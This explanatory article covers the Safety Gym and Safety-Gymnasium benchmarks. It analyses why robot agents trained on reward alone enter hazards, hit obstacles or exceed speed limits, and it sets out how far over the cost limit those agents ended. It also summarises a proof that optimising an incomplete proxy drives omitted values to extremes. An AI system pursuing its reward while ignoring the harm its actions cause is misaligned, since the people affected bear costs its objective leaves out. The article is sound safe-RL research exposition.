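# Reward and harm in agents trained without safety constraints: results from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

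## The environments, the agents and how harm is counted

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are collections of simulated robot environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, and a group at Peking University rebuilt and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. In each environment, a robot performs a task, such as driving to a marked goal, on a floor scattered with things it should avoid. The software records reward for progress on the task and cost for each moment in which the robot does something unsafe. Because the two are recorded separately, researchers can train an agent on reward alone and then measure how much harm it caused, as both groups did. The harm is simulated and consists of the events the designers chose to count, so what the results mean depends a good deal on how those events are counted.

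### Reinforcement learning, with and without a constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At every time step the agent receives an observation, such as a set of sensor readings, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over the possible actions. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a time limit, and the return is the sum of reward over that episode. Training changes the network to raise the expected return. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, points out that the reward function alone determines how such an agent behaves after training, and that a good one is hard to design because it must settle the trade-off between task performance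 and safety.

Most of the relevant agents were trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) or proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), both by John Schulman and colleagues. In both algorithms, the agent repeatedly runs its current policy for tens of thousands of steps. The algorithm then estimates whether each action led to better or worse results than usual from that situation, and changes the network to make the better actions more likely. The main danger is changing the policy too much at once, because data gathered under the old policy are unreliable for judging a very different one. TRPO limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones on average. PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by using an objective that gives no further credit for pushing an action's probability outside a band around its old value. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji,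 Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets that band at 20 percent either way.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO and TRPO, neither of which refers to safety, using a reward function that contained no information about the costs. An agent trained this way is called unconstrained.

To say what the alternative would be, both groups use the constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that goes back to work by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. Ray and colleagues fold all safety requirements into a single cost, which gives the problem

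maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, Σ adds each up over one episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost limit. A constrained agent trains on the whole problem, while an unconstrained agent trains only on the part before "subject to". Researchers use the limit only to evaluate the unconstrained agent.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in three episodes and 100 in the fourth meets a limit of 25, as does one that incurs 25 every time. Safety Gym supplies the costs, but the system's designer sets the limit, d. Ray and colleagues chose 25, and Ji and colleagues kept that value.

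OpenAI uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why cost is kept separate from reward instead of being subtracted from it. The car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody has to set the fine before training starts, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be worth the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, somebody sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Unconstrained agents in Safety Gym are trained without any such fine.

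### Robots, tasks and unsafe elements

Safety Gym comes with three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it must coordinate both controls even to go straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg, and it must learn to walk before it can do the tasks.

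Each robot can face three tasks. In Goal, it must reach a marked circle, which moves to a new place when the robot arrives. In Button, it must touch the highlighted button among several, after which another lights up. In Push, it must move a box into a goal circle. The rewards are dense, meaning that the agent receives some reward at nearly every step, not only when it succeeds. In Goal, for example, it gains reward in proportion to how much closer it got to the circle since the previous step, loses reward for moving away, and gets a bonus on arrival. The reward in Push is the sum of two such terms, one for bringing the robot closer to the box and one for bringing the box closer to the goal.

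Five kinds of element can incur cost:

- Hazards are circles on the floor with no physical substance. The robot can drive across one without slowing down, and it incurs cost for every step it spends inside.
- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects. The robot can shove them aside, and touching or moving one incurs cost.
- Pillars are rigid and fixed in place, so they block the robot. Contact incurs cost.
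- Buttons are small immovable spheres. In the Button task, pressing any button other than the highlighted one incurs cost.
- Gremlins are objects that keep moving along a path of their own, and the robot has to stay out of their way. Contact incurs cost.

Hazards are the only element without a physical body, so they don't affect the robot's movement. A pillar obstructs the robot even if collisions with it aren't counted.

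Safety Gym's standard costs are 0 or 1 at each step. The default settings in *engine.py*, the file in OpenAI's code that builds the environments, include one that converts every cost to 0 or 1. According to Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), another loader for the suite, the total for a step is also 1 if any single cost is positive. A robot that stands in a hazard while leaning on a vase therefore incurs 1, not 2, and grazing a vase incurs the same cost as ramming it. Cost does increase with duration, so a robot that stays in a hazard for 100 steps incurs 100, while one that clips ten hazards for two steps each incurs 20. Cost in Safety Gym thus measures time spent in unsafe situations, not the number of accidents or their severity.

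Every combination of robot and task exists at three levels, which makes 27 environments. Researchers use level 0, which has no unsafe elements, to test whether an agent can do the task at all. They measure harm in the 18 environments at levels 1 and 2. Each environment's name combines its robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot in the Goal task at level 1. The table lists the contents of two of the tasks, taken from Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* and *Push* documentation pages, which credit these environments to Safety Gym.

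| Environment | Area in which objects appear | Objects that incur cost | Unsafe-looking objects that incur none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal0 | 2 × 2 | none | none |
| Goal1 | 3 × 3 | 8 hazards | 1 vase |
| Goal2 | 4 × 4 | 10 hazards, 10 vases | none |
| Push0 | 2 × 2 | none | none |
| Push1 | 3 × 3 | 2 hazards | 1 pillar |
| Push2 | 4 × 4 | 4 hazards, 4 pillars | none |

The floor grows with the level, so the density of costly objects rises less from level 1 to level 2 than their number does. In Goal, the density rises from about 0.9 to 1.25 objects per unit of area, although the density of hazards alone falls. In Push, it rises from about 0.2 to 0.5.

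As the last column shows, the robot can hit the vase in Goal1 and the pillar in Push1 without incurring any cost. This is deliberate. In the code printed in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, a setting excludes the Goal1 vase from the cost calculation, and OpenAI's developers warn in their README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that adding an obstacle to a scene does not automatically add a constraint. All the cost in Goal1 and Push1 therefore comes from hazards, so the published figures for these two tasks leave out some contact that a reader might well regard as harm. Button1 has no such gap, because its hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons all count toward the cost.

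The environment places the robot and the objects at random at the start of every episode. When the robot completes a goal partway through an episode, the environment picks a new goal without rearranging the other objects. Ray and colleagues chose random layouts so that an agent could not succeed by memorising one path. The random layouts also affect how to read the cost figures, because an agent can avoid hazards only by responding to their positions in the current episode.

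### What the robot senses

An agent can learn to avoid hazards only if its observations let it detect them. The robots have motion sensors (an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a velocity sensor, plus joint sensors where the robot has joints). They detect objects through simulated lidars, each a ring of distance readings around the robot for one kind of object. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* explains that the vase lidar detects only vases.

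The code in *engine.py* turns all object lidars off by default, but the standard tasks enable the ones they need. In Goal1 and Goal2, according to Safety-Gymnasium, the robot gets 48 lidar readings: 16 for the goal, 16 for hazards and 16 for vases, each covering one direction out to a distance of 3 units. Push1 and Push2 have no vases but add lidars for the box and the pillars, which brings the total to 64. The readings are local and don't give the agent a map of the floor, but their range is long enough for it to detect a hazard in its path well before reaching it.

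Unconstrained agents get the same observations as constrained ones because the environment's settings, not the training algorithm, determine what an agent observes. At each step, the environment returns the cost in a record of extra information, separate from the observation and the reward, and an algorithm can use or ignore that record. In the loader by Horizon Robotics, for instance, the option for unconstrained training removes the cost from the training signal and leaves the observations unchanged. An unconstrained agent that drives through a hazard therefore has the hazard's direction and distance among its inputs, but nothing in its training signal rewards avoiding the hazard for its own sake.

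### Return, episodic cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues track three quantities during training. The return, averaged over recent episodes, measures how well the agent does the task. The episodic cost is the total cost of an episode, also averaged over recent episodes. When the cost at each step is either 0 or 1, it equals the average number of steps per episode with an unsafe event. The cost rate is the total cost since training began divided by the total number of steps.

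Episodes in these experiments last 1,000 steps. An agent with an episodic cost of exactly 25 in every episode has an unsafe event at 25 of those steps, a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. This rate stays the same however long training lasts. After 10,000 episodes, the agent has accumulated 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million, which is still 0.025. Published plots therefore show the target at 25 for episodic cost and at 0.025 for cost rate.

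An agent can still pass on one measure and fail on the other. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 60 per episode in the first half of training and 10 in the second half. Its final episodic cost is 10, well within the limit, but its cost rate is 0.035, above the target, because the rate averages cost over all of training. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate for judging safety during learning because it includes this early damage. They also concede that a very long run can average away a bad start, and that an agent whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

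Both groups also publish normalised scores. Each divides return by the return of unconstrained PPO, so PPO scores 1, but they normalise cost differently, which makes the scores easy to misread. Ray and colleagues divide the agent's excess over the limit of 25 by PPO's excess, so 0 means the agent meets the limit and 1 means it is as far over as PPO. Ji and colleagues divide the episodic cost by the limit, so 1 means the cost is exactly at the limit of 25.

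In Safety Gym, Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three independent runs per environment, each using a different random seed. With so few runs, small differences between PPO and TRPO deserve little weight. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that the results may not be the best each could achieve.

OpenAI included unconstrained agents in Safety Gym to demonstrate that the environments are not "trivially" safe. If an agent that pursued only reward also avoided the hazards, every safety method would pass and the benchmark would be useless for comparing them. The unconstrained runs check the benchmark's design by confirming that the task and the safety requirement conflict, and that doing well at one does not ensure the other. OpenAI chose the number of hazards and the size of the floor, and it wanted environments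 with this conflict. The runs can therefore show how agents behave when reward and safety conflict, but they are not evidence of how often that happens elsewhere.

### What Safety-Gymnasium kept and added

OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and expects no further updates, and the library it used to connect to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, lost support after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite as Safety-Gymnasium, which works with MuJoCo directly. They kept Point, Car and Doggo, the three tasks and the main unsafe elements, but adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating. Scores from the two suites therefore measure the same kinds of things, but their exact values are not directly comparable.

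Safety-Gymnasium added two robots. Ant has four legs, each with two driven hinges. Racecar steers like a real car, with the agent setting the speed of the rear wheels and the angle of the front ones. With five robots, four tasks and two levels, the suite has 40 single-robot navigation environments with costs. The fourth task is Circle. OpenAI had included a version of it only for debugging. The robot earns reward for moving fast along a large circle, part of which is cut off by boundary lines. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond the boundary.

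The velocity tasks have no objects to avoid. Six simulated bodies that are standard in reinforcement learning research (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer and Walker2d) earn reward for moving forward quickly and incur a cost of 1 at each step on which their speed exceeds a threshold. Speed therefore brings both reward and, above the threshold, cost, whereas in the navigation tasks the sources of harm may or may not lie on the way to the goal.

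Ji and colleagues object to Safety Gym's 0-or-1 costs. They argue that hitting a vase hard should incur a higher cost than nudging it, and that recording several simultaneous violations as a single 1 loses information. But their own formulas for Circle and the velocity tasks also give a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, so an episode's cost in those tasks is the number of unsafe steps. They do not state which rule their other navigation tasks follow, so a total cost of 200 in their results for Goal2 or Button1 may not mean exactly 200 unsafe steps.

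The suite also includes tasks for teams of agents. In the multi-agent velocity tasks, each agent controls part of one body, such as one leg of the Ant. The agents share a single reward, but each has its own cost limit. In other tasks the agents have separate bodies. In Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* task, for example, each agent must reach a goal of its own colour without entering hazards or colliding with the others. The suite also adds tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, and tasks in which a pair of simulated hands throw and catch a ball while keeping the forefinger's joints within a restricted range.

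Alongside the environments, Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of 16 training algorithms, most of them constrained. They ran their comparison on 54 environments: the 40 navigation environments, six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent ones. PPO was the unconstrained agent in their single-agent results. For the multi-agent tasks they used MAPPO and HAPPO, which are related to PPO and TRPO and also train on reward alone.

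## What the reward function predicts about harm

An unconstrained agent learns nothing about cost, but its cost still changes during training because each network update alters where the robot goes and how fast, and so how often it enters a hazard or hits a pillar. Harm rises if the behaviour that earns reward also causes harm, and falls if harm interferes with the task. The reward functions and floor layouts are public, so readers can work out much of this before looking at any trained agent.

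### How training on reward changes cost

Training can be viewed as a long series of small changes to the policy, each of which makes it slightly better at earning reward. If an agent earns more by driving faster, and driving faster causes more collisions, each change makes the agent faster and therefore more harmful, even though collisions play no part in calculating the change. If collisions slow the agent down instead, the same kind of training reduces them. If the rewarded changes don't affect collisions, the number of collisions stays roughly the same.

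The same argument in symbols uses θ for the network's weights, J_r(θ) for the expected return and J_c(θ) for the expected episodic cost. The gradient ∇J_r lists how fast the return rises as each weight increases. A small training step of size α along that gradient is

θ′ = θ + α ∇J_r(θ)

and, for small α, it changes the expected cost by

J_c(θ′) − J_c(θ) ≈ α ∇J_r(θ) · ∇J_c(θ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when changes that raise return also tend to raise cost, negative when they tend to lower cost, and close to zero when the two are unrelated.

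If an agent is trained with a penalty of size λ on cost, each step follows ∇J_r − λ∇J_c, and the change in cost becomes α(∇J_r · ∇J_c − λ‖∇J_c‖²). The added term is never positive, so the penalty always pushes cost down, and a large enough λ outweighs any incentive from the reward to raise it. Without that term, an unconstrained agent's cost can fall only as a side effect of earning more reward.

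These formulas describe plain gradient steps, which differ somewhat from the steps TRPO and PPO take. TRPO rescales the gradient according to how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities, which can in principle change the sign of the result. PPO takes several steps on each batch of data. Both algorithms estimate the gradient from samples. Both also use one network for all situations, so an update based on one situation can change behaviour in another. The argument therefore predicts a tendency, not the outcome of every update. The tendency depends on the kind of unsafe element.

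### Hazards and the floor of PointGoal1

Hazards have almost no connection with reward. They don't slow the robot down, so removing all of them from a layout in the Goal task would leave the return of every possible path unchanged. Reward gives the agent no reason to seek out hazards, and the only reason it gives to avoid them comes from the positions of the goals.

Cost can still change during training. The code in *engine.py* checks at the start of each episode that the robot isn't already incurring cost, so a robot that never moves incurs none. Training on reward makes the robot travel, which takes it across hazards. The standard tasks also have no walls, so an unskilled robot can wander away from the hazards, while a skilled one stays among them because the goals are there. Both effects make the inner product positive early in training. However, an untrained robot may come to rest inside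 a hazard and incur cost for hundreds of steps, in which case learning to move on reduces its cost.

How much cost should a competent robot incur if it takes no notice of hazards? For PointGoal1, a rough answer requires only the layout. The eight hazards lie in a 3 × 3 square, an area of 9. zifanwu's *CAL* (2024), a research code release that contains a modified copy of Safety Gym, gives the hazards in the Goal task a radius of 0.2, overriding the general default of 0.3. The cost function there measures from the centre of the robot, so the robot's own size doesn't matter. The share of the floor that incurs cost is therefore

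8 × π × 0.2² / 9 ≈ 0.112

A robot that spread its time evenly over the square would be in hazards 11.2 percent of the time. Over a 1,000-step episode, its cost would be about 112, roughly four and a half times the limit of 25.

The estimate doesn't depend on speed, because a robot that doubles its speed crosses twice as many hazards but spends half as many steps in each. So once an agent has learned to keep moving between goals, its return can still rise as it gets faster while its cost stays about the same.

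Robots don't spend equal time on every part of the floor, and one placement rule raises the estimate while another lowers it. The code keeps the hazards' centres 0.18 away from the edge of the square, which crowds them slightly towards the middle, where they cover about 14 percent of the floor. It also keeps the centres of goals and hazards at least 0.485 apart, so no part of a hazard comes within 0.285 of a goal's centre, and hazards reach their usual density only about 0.7 units away. Two random points in the region where goals can appear are on average about 1.25 units apart, so a robot driving from one goal to the next spends a good part of each trip where hazards are sparse. A robot completely indifferent to hazards could therefore have a cost somewhat below 112, and the PointGoal1 costs that Ray and colleagues measured are below 100.

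The same calculation predicts less harm from hazards in PointGoal2 than in PointGoal1, even though level 2 is harder. Its ten hazards are the same size but cover only 7.9 percent of a floor with an area of 16, so the agent should spend about 79 steps per episode in them. Any increase in harm from level 1 to level 2 should therefore come mainly from the ten vases.

Ji and colleagues left open whether a robot in their hazards incurs a flat cost of 0 or 1 at each step. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom*, the documentation page for fixed objects, gives a graded formula in which the cost is a weight multiplied by the difference between the hazard's radius and the robot's distance from its centre. With a weight of 1, OpenAI's default, no step inside a single hazard could incur more than 0.2, and the evenly spread robot would incur only about 7 per episode. If a robot that keeps moving has a Goal1 cost of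 several tens, the 0-or-1 rule is almost certainly in force.

### What a detour gives up

Avoiding a hazard takes very little extra driving, so reward gives the robot little reason to go through it. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the centre of a hazard of radius r. The direct path across is 2r long, and the path round the edge is half the circumference, πr. Going round adds (π − 2)r, which is 0.23 units for a radius of 0.2.

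A single isolated hazard of radius r adds at most (π − 2)r to the path, when the direct path goes through its centre. If the direct path crosses off-centre, let φ be half the angle between the entry and exit points, as seen from the centre. The direct path through the hazard is then 2r sin φ long and the path round the edge is 2rφ, so going round adds 2r(φ − sin φ), which grows with φ. A robot that detects the hazard in advance can shorten the detour by turning early. On a trip that starts and ends 0.6 units from the centre, on opposite sides, the shortest safe path is 1.27 units long, compared with 1.2 for the direct path.

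Most crossings are off-centre, and many trips meet no hazard. Averaged over all the places where a straight path can cut a hazard, going round the edge adds (2 − π/2)r, or about 0.09 units, and avoids about 0.31 units of driving inside it. At the hazard density of PointGoal1, a robot that went round every hazard in its way would drive only about 3 percent further. These figures are purely geometric, and real driving is harder because a robot with momentum needs some margin, and where two hazards touch, it has to go round both.

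A detour also forfeits none of the reward for reaching the goal. Safety-Gymnasium gives the distance reward at each step as

rₜ = (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)β

where Dₜ is the distance to the goal after step t and β is a fixed scale. Adding this up over a trip of T steps gives

β[(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)] = β(D₀ − Dₜ), with t = T

Every intermediate distance is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last distances remain in the sum. If the robot has to move away from the goal to get around a hazard, it loses some reward and earns it all back on the far side. In OpenAI's code, β and the bonus for arrival are both 1 by default, and the robot arrives when its centre is within 0.3 units of the goal's. A goal that starts 1.5 units away therefore gives a total reward of about 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, whatever route the robot takes.

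The detour does take time. New goals keep appearing until the 1,000 steps are over, so a robot that drives 3 percent further at the same speed reaches about 3 percent fewer of them. Training algorithms usually also discount later reward slightly, which further favours arriving early. Reward therefore slightly favours the straight line, even through a hazard, and training on it would tend to remove any habit of swerving round hazards. But this effect is weak, and it stops once the path is straight. The agent gains nothing by entering a hazard that isn't on its way, or by stopping inside one.

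### Pillars, gremlins and other solid objects

Pillars are different because they stop the robot. A robot pressed against a pillar gets no closer to its goal, so it earns no distance reward, and it incurs cost at every step. Getting free raises return and lowers cost, so the inner product is negative here, and the agent should learn from reward alone to steer around pillars.

The reward shouldn't teach the agent to leave a gap between itself and the pillars, though. A robot that scrapes along a pillar for 20 steps incurs a cost of 20, but if the contact barely slows it down, it loses hardly any reward. We would therefore expect unconstrained agents to learn not to get stuck on pillars but to keep brushing against them.

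Reward gives the agent a weaker incentive to avoid gremlins. In *engine.py*, each gremlin is a block with the same low density as a vase, and it circles a fixed point at a radius of 0.3. A collision may knock the robot off course, but the gremlin then moves on, so it is unlikely to trap the robot for long. Vases obstruct the robot even less, because it can push them out of the way. They can also keep adding cost after contact ends, because the code has a separate cost for a vase's velocity and a vase may continue to slide after the robot hits it. A vase affects reward almost as little as a hazard does, which is why the vases in PointGoal2 could add so much cost.

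In the Button task, after the robot presses the correct button, the environment picks the next one at random and ignores contact with any button for ten steps. If it picks a different button, the one just pressed becomes a wrong button, and the robot starts to incur cost if it is still touching it when the ten steps are over. Reward favours leaving promptly for the next button, which reduces this cost. On the way, however, the agent has the same weak incentive to drive straight through hazards as in the Goal task.

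### Tasks in which the rewarded motion is the harmful one

In the velocity tasks, let v be the agent's typical speed and T the number of steps in an episode. The return is roughly proportional to Tv, and the expected cost is T times the probability that the agent exceeds the speed threshold at a given step. Under ordinary variation around v, raising v either increases that probability or leaves it unchanged, so making the agent faster doesn't lower its expected cost.

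While the agent is slow, cost is zero and reward seems unrelated to it. Cost climbs steeply as the agent's typical speed approaches the threshold, then levels off, because an agent that exceeds the threshold at every step has already reached the maximum cost. An unconstrained agent should end up near that maximum if its body can sustain a speed above the threshold.

Circle works in a similar way, but with a lower ceiling. In OpenAI's original version, which *CAL* also contains, the reward at each step is

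0.1 × s / (1 + |d − R|)

where s is the robot's speed around the centre, d is its distance from the centre and R is the radius of the circle, 1.5 by default. An agent earns most by driving fast exactly on the circle, and that route leads over the boundary lines. According to *Geom*, there are two such lines at level 1 and four at level 2. Only part of each lap lies beyond them, so cost should approach that share of the episode and not the whole of it. If the lines stood at three quarters of the radius, for example, two of them would put 46 percent of the lap out of bounds, and four would put 92 percent out of bounds. To stay safe, the agent has to give up the full lap, and with it some of the motion that earns the reward.

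### When omitted variables go to extremes

According to a well-known argument, an optimiser will drive whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person would like more of each. A machine maximises a proxy objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A single constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s of the world are feasible. C increases strictly with every attribute, so the attributes share one budget, and more of any one of them uses some of it up.

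Under these assumptions, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. They give further conditions under which the person's total utility must eventually fall below any chosen level. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes that compete for the user's limited attention: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content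 and community well-being. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

In Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, the unmentioned attribute is safety, meaning time spent without incurring cost. The theorem applies only if safety and reward draw on the same limited resource. This is approximately true in the velocity tasks, where an agent can gain speed only by giving up time below the threshold, and in Circle, where it can complete full laps only by giving up time inside the boundary. The match isn't exact, because an agent already above the threshold loses no further safety by going faster, but by then safety is already at or near its minimum, as the theorem predicts.

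Hazards do not meet the assumption. The shared budget would have to be time, and going around a hazard does take a little time. But once the robot is driving in straight lines, spending more time in hazards frees nothing that could earn reward, so the exchange in the proof is no longer possible. A robot parked in a hazard would incur the maximum cost of 1,000 per episode and reach no goals. Training on reward should instead lead to whatever cost the robot incurs on straight paths between goals, which is around 100 in PointGoal1, far below the maximum but still several times the limit.

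Pillars fit the assumption even less well, because a robot stuck against one can become safer and earn more reward at the same time. The same may be true of gremlins when they block the robot.

The distinction also affects which remedies would help. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains if the machine keeps every attribute that the proxy leaves out at its starting value while it improves the others. A cost limit is similar, except that it allows some harm and somebody has to specify what counts as harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss a different remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises a misspecified objective. That could work well in a velocity task, where an agent incurs no cost if its training stops while it is still below the threshold. It would achieve much less in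 PointGoal1, because the agent incurs most of its hazard cost as soon as it can travel steadily from goal to goal, and further training mainly makes it faster.

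## Reward and cost at the end of training

Three sets of published results give final scores for agents trained on reward alone. One, from OpenAI, covers Safety Gym, and the other two, from overlapping teams at Peking University, cover Safety-Gymnasium. In all three, PPO finished above the cost limit of 25 in every task, with unsafe steps ranging from about 33 to 960 per 1,000. Most of that difference depends on whether the task rewards the same motion that incurs cost.

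### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues averaged final return and cost over the last five epochs of training, which lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. An epoch is one batch of experience, 30,000 steps for Point and Car and 60,000 for Doggo, so each run's final figures are averages over 150 episodes for Point and Car and 300 for Doggo. The agents were still exploring in those episodes, because PPO and TRPO sample actions from the policy's probabilities while they gather data.

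The unconstrained agents did well at the tasks. Even Doggo learned to walk and earned high returns. Ray and colleagues conclude that these agents got their high returns by taking unsafe actions. The final scores support only the slightly weaker claim that high returns and unsafe actions occurred together.

The absolute costs are harder to determine, because the tables of final scores are normalised to PPO. TRPO's normalised excess cost averaged 1.13, so it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did, but this figure doesn't show by how much either exceeded it.

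The tables imply that PPO's average cost must have ended above the limit of 25 in all 18 environments. If PPO had met the limit in any of them, its normalised score there would have been 0, or enormous if only some of the three runs had met it. Its average score over the 18 environments could then hardly have been exactly 1.

Only the learning curves show absolute values. The cost axis runs to 80 in PointGoal1, 250 in PointGoal2 and 300 in CarButton1. Each axis covers the highest average cost that any of the five tested algorithms reached during training, so its upper limit is a rough ceiling on PPO's final cost. In PointGoal1, for instance, PPO's final cost was between 25 and about 80.

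### Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues divide cost by the limit of 25 in their main table, so multiplying by 25 recovers the cost per episode. For PPO, this gives about 48 in PointGoal1 (1.93 in the table), 402 in CarButton1 (16.09), 828 in DoggoCircle1 (33.14), and 958 in AntVelocity (38.33). An appendix lists absolute scores for all 46 single-agent tasks, some of which differ slightly from the converted values, such as 399 for CarButton1 and 944 for AntVelocity. These scores come from ten evaluations across several seeds.

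According to *BaseTask*, a page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, every cost is either 0 or 1 at a given step by default. In Goal1 and Push1, where only hazards count, the total cost is therefore the number of steps spent in hazards. The total is more ambiguous in tasks with several sources of cost, because the documentation doesn't specify whether a robot that touches a vase inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1 or 2 at that step.

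The table summarises PPO's costs from the appendix. The last column averages across the robots in each row.

| Tasks | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 45 (Ant) | 106 (Racecar) | 63 |
| Goal, level 2 | 123 (Doggo) | 216 (Car) | 164 |
| Button, level 1 | 111 (Ant) | 399 (Car) | 239 |
| Button, level 2 | 95 (Ant) | 334 (Car) | 215 |
| Push, level 1 | 33 (Doggo) | 181 (Car) | 76 |
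| Push, level 2 | 33 (Doggo) | 214 (Racecar) | 95 |
| Circle, level 1 | 203 (Point) | 828 (Doggo) | 411 |
| Circle, level 2 (Ant, Car, Doggo and Racecar) | 402 (Car) | 831 (Racecar) | 603 |
| Velocity | 171 (Swimmer) | 960 (Humanoid) | 742 |

### Velocity and Circle, where reward pays for the costly motion

Four of the six velocity agents were over the speed threshold almost all the time. Humanoid had a cost of 960, Ant 944, HalfCheetah 933 and Walker2d 900, out of a possible 1,000.

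These numbers depend heavily on how the developers chose the thresholds. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, they trained PPO on each body for a million steps, measured the highest speed it reached, and set the threshold at half of that. The benchmark therefore counts how often PPO exceeds half its own top speed. An unconstrained agent that learns to run fairly well will be over the threshold for most of the episode, so a cost above 900 is almost built into the task and is not a finding about how unsafe PPO is.

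HalfCheetah and Swimmer are at the two ends of the range. For both bodies, the reward at each step is roughly the forward speed. HalfCheetah's return of 7,014 over 1,000 steps implies an average speed of about 7, more than double its threshold of 3.2. Swimmer's return of 121 implies an average of about 0.12, about half its threshold of 0.23. Swimmer moves by oscillating, so its speed rises and falls and probably exceeds the threshold only at the peaks. That would explain why its cost is 171 and not 900.

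Hopper's cost is in between, at 543. One likely reason is that a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls over, so a fast but unsteady Hopper has fewer steps to incur cost.

A low cost can also mean that an agent never learned to do the task well. In the multi-agent version of Humanoid, where two agents share control of the body, MAPPO had a cost of only 159, but its return was 975, compared with 9,118 for the single PPO agent. In the four multi-agent Ant and HalfCheetah tasks, MAPPO's returns were much closer to PPO's, and its costs were between 894 and 981.

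In Circle at level 1, which has two boundary lines, Ant had a cost of 420 and Racecar 397. At level 2, which has four, their costs were 736 and 831. The costs roughly doubled with the number of lines, as one would expect if the robots followed the circle regardless of the boundary.

The other Circle figures are harder to compare because the episodes probably differed in length. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* gives an episode length of 500 steps, but an agent that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step could not reach 828 in 500 steps, so at least some of the runs must have used longer episodes. Most likely, Ant, Doggo and Racecar had 1,000 steps while PPO's Point and Car had 500. At level 1, Point and Car would then have been out of bounds for 41 and 42 percent of the episode, almost the same as Ant's 42 percent and Racecar's 40. Several constrained agents also earned about 1.7 times PPO's return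 in PointCircle1 and CarCircle1, which is hard to explain unless they had more steps.

Doggo's two Circle results appear to be swapped. Its cost is 828 at level 1 and 443 at level 2, whereas Ant, Car and Racecar all had about twice as much cost at level 2 as at level 1. Swapping Doggo's results would bring it closely in line with the other robots, so the 828 listed for DoggoCircle1, one of the highest costs in the main table, probably belongs to level 2, the stricter version of the task.

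### Goal, where harm is incidental

Costs are much lower in the Goal tasks, where entering a hazard earns the robot almost no extra reward. In PointGoal1, the PPO agent spent 48 of every 1,000 steps in hazards. That is a little under half the floor-area estimate of 112, which assumes the robot spends its time evenly across the square. The lower figure fits the expectation that hazards are sparse along the routes between goals.

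PPO's return in PointGoal1 was 26. If Safety-Gymnasium kept OpenAI's reward scale, in which a typical goal is worth about 2, the robot reached roughly a dozen goals per episode and spent about four steps in hazards for each. It drove competently but regularly entered hazards, and these violations added up to nearly twice the limit.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports similar scores. OmniSafe is another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and several of its developers also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. After 10 million steps, its PPO agent had a return of 25.4 ± 5.4 and a cost of 55.7 ± 35.6 in PointGoal1, and a return of 33.4 ± 2.9 and a cost of 58.1 ± 42.1 in CarGoal1. The ± values are standard deviations.

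The results change sharply at level 2. OmniSafe's agent had a return of 25.5 ± 2.5 in PointGoal2, practically the same as at level 1, but its cost was 159.3 ± 87.1, almost three times as high. Ji and colleagues found the same with four other robots:

- Ant's return went from 82 to 86, and its cost from 45 to 166.
- Car's return went from 33 to 32, and its cost from 59 to 216.
- Doggo's return went from 43 to 42, and its cost from 57 to 123.
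- Racecar's return went from 11.3 to 9.6, and its cost from 106 to 158.

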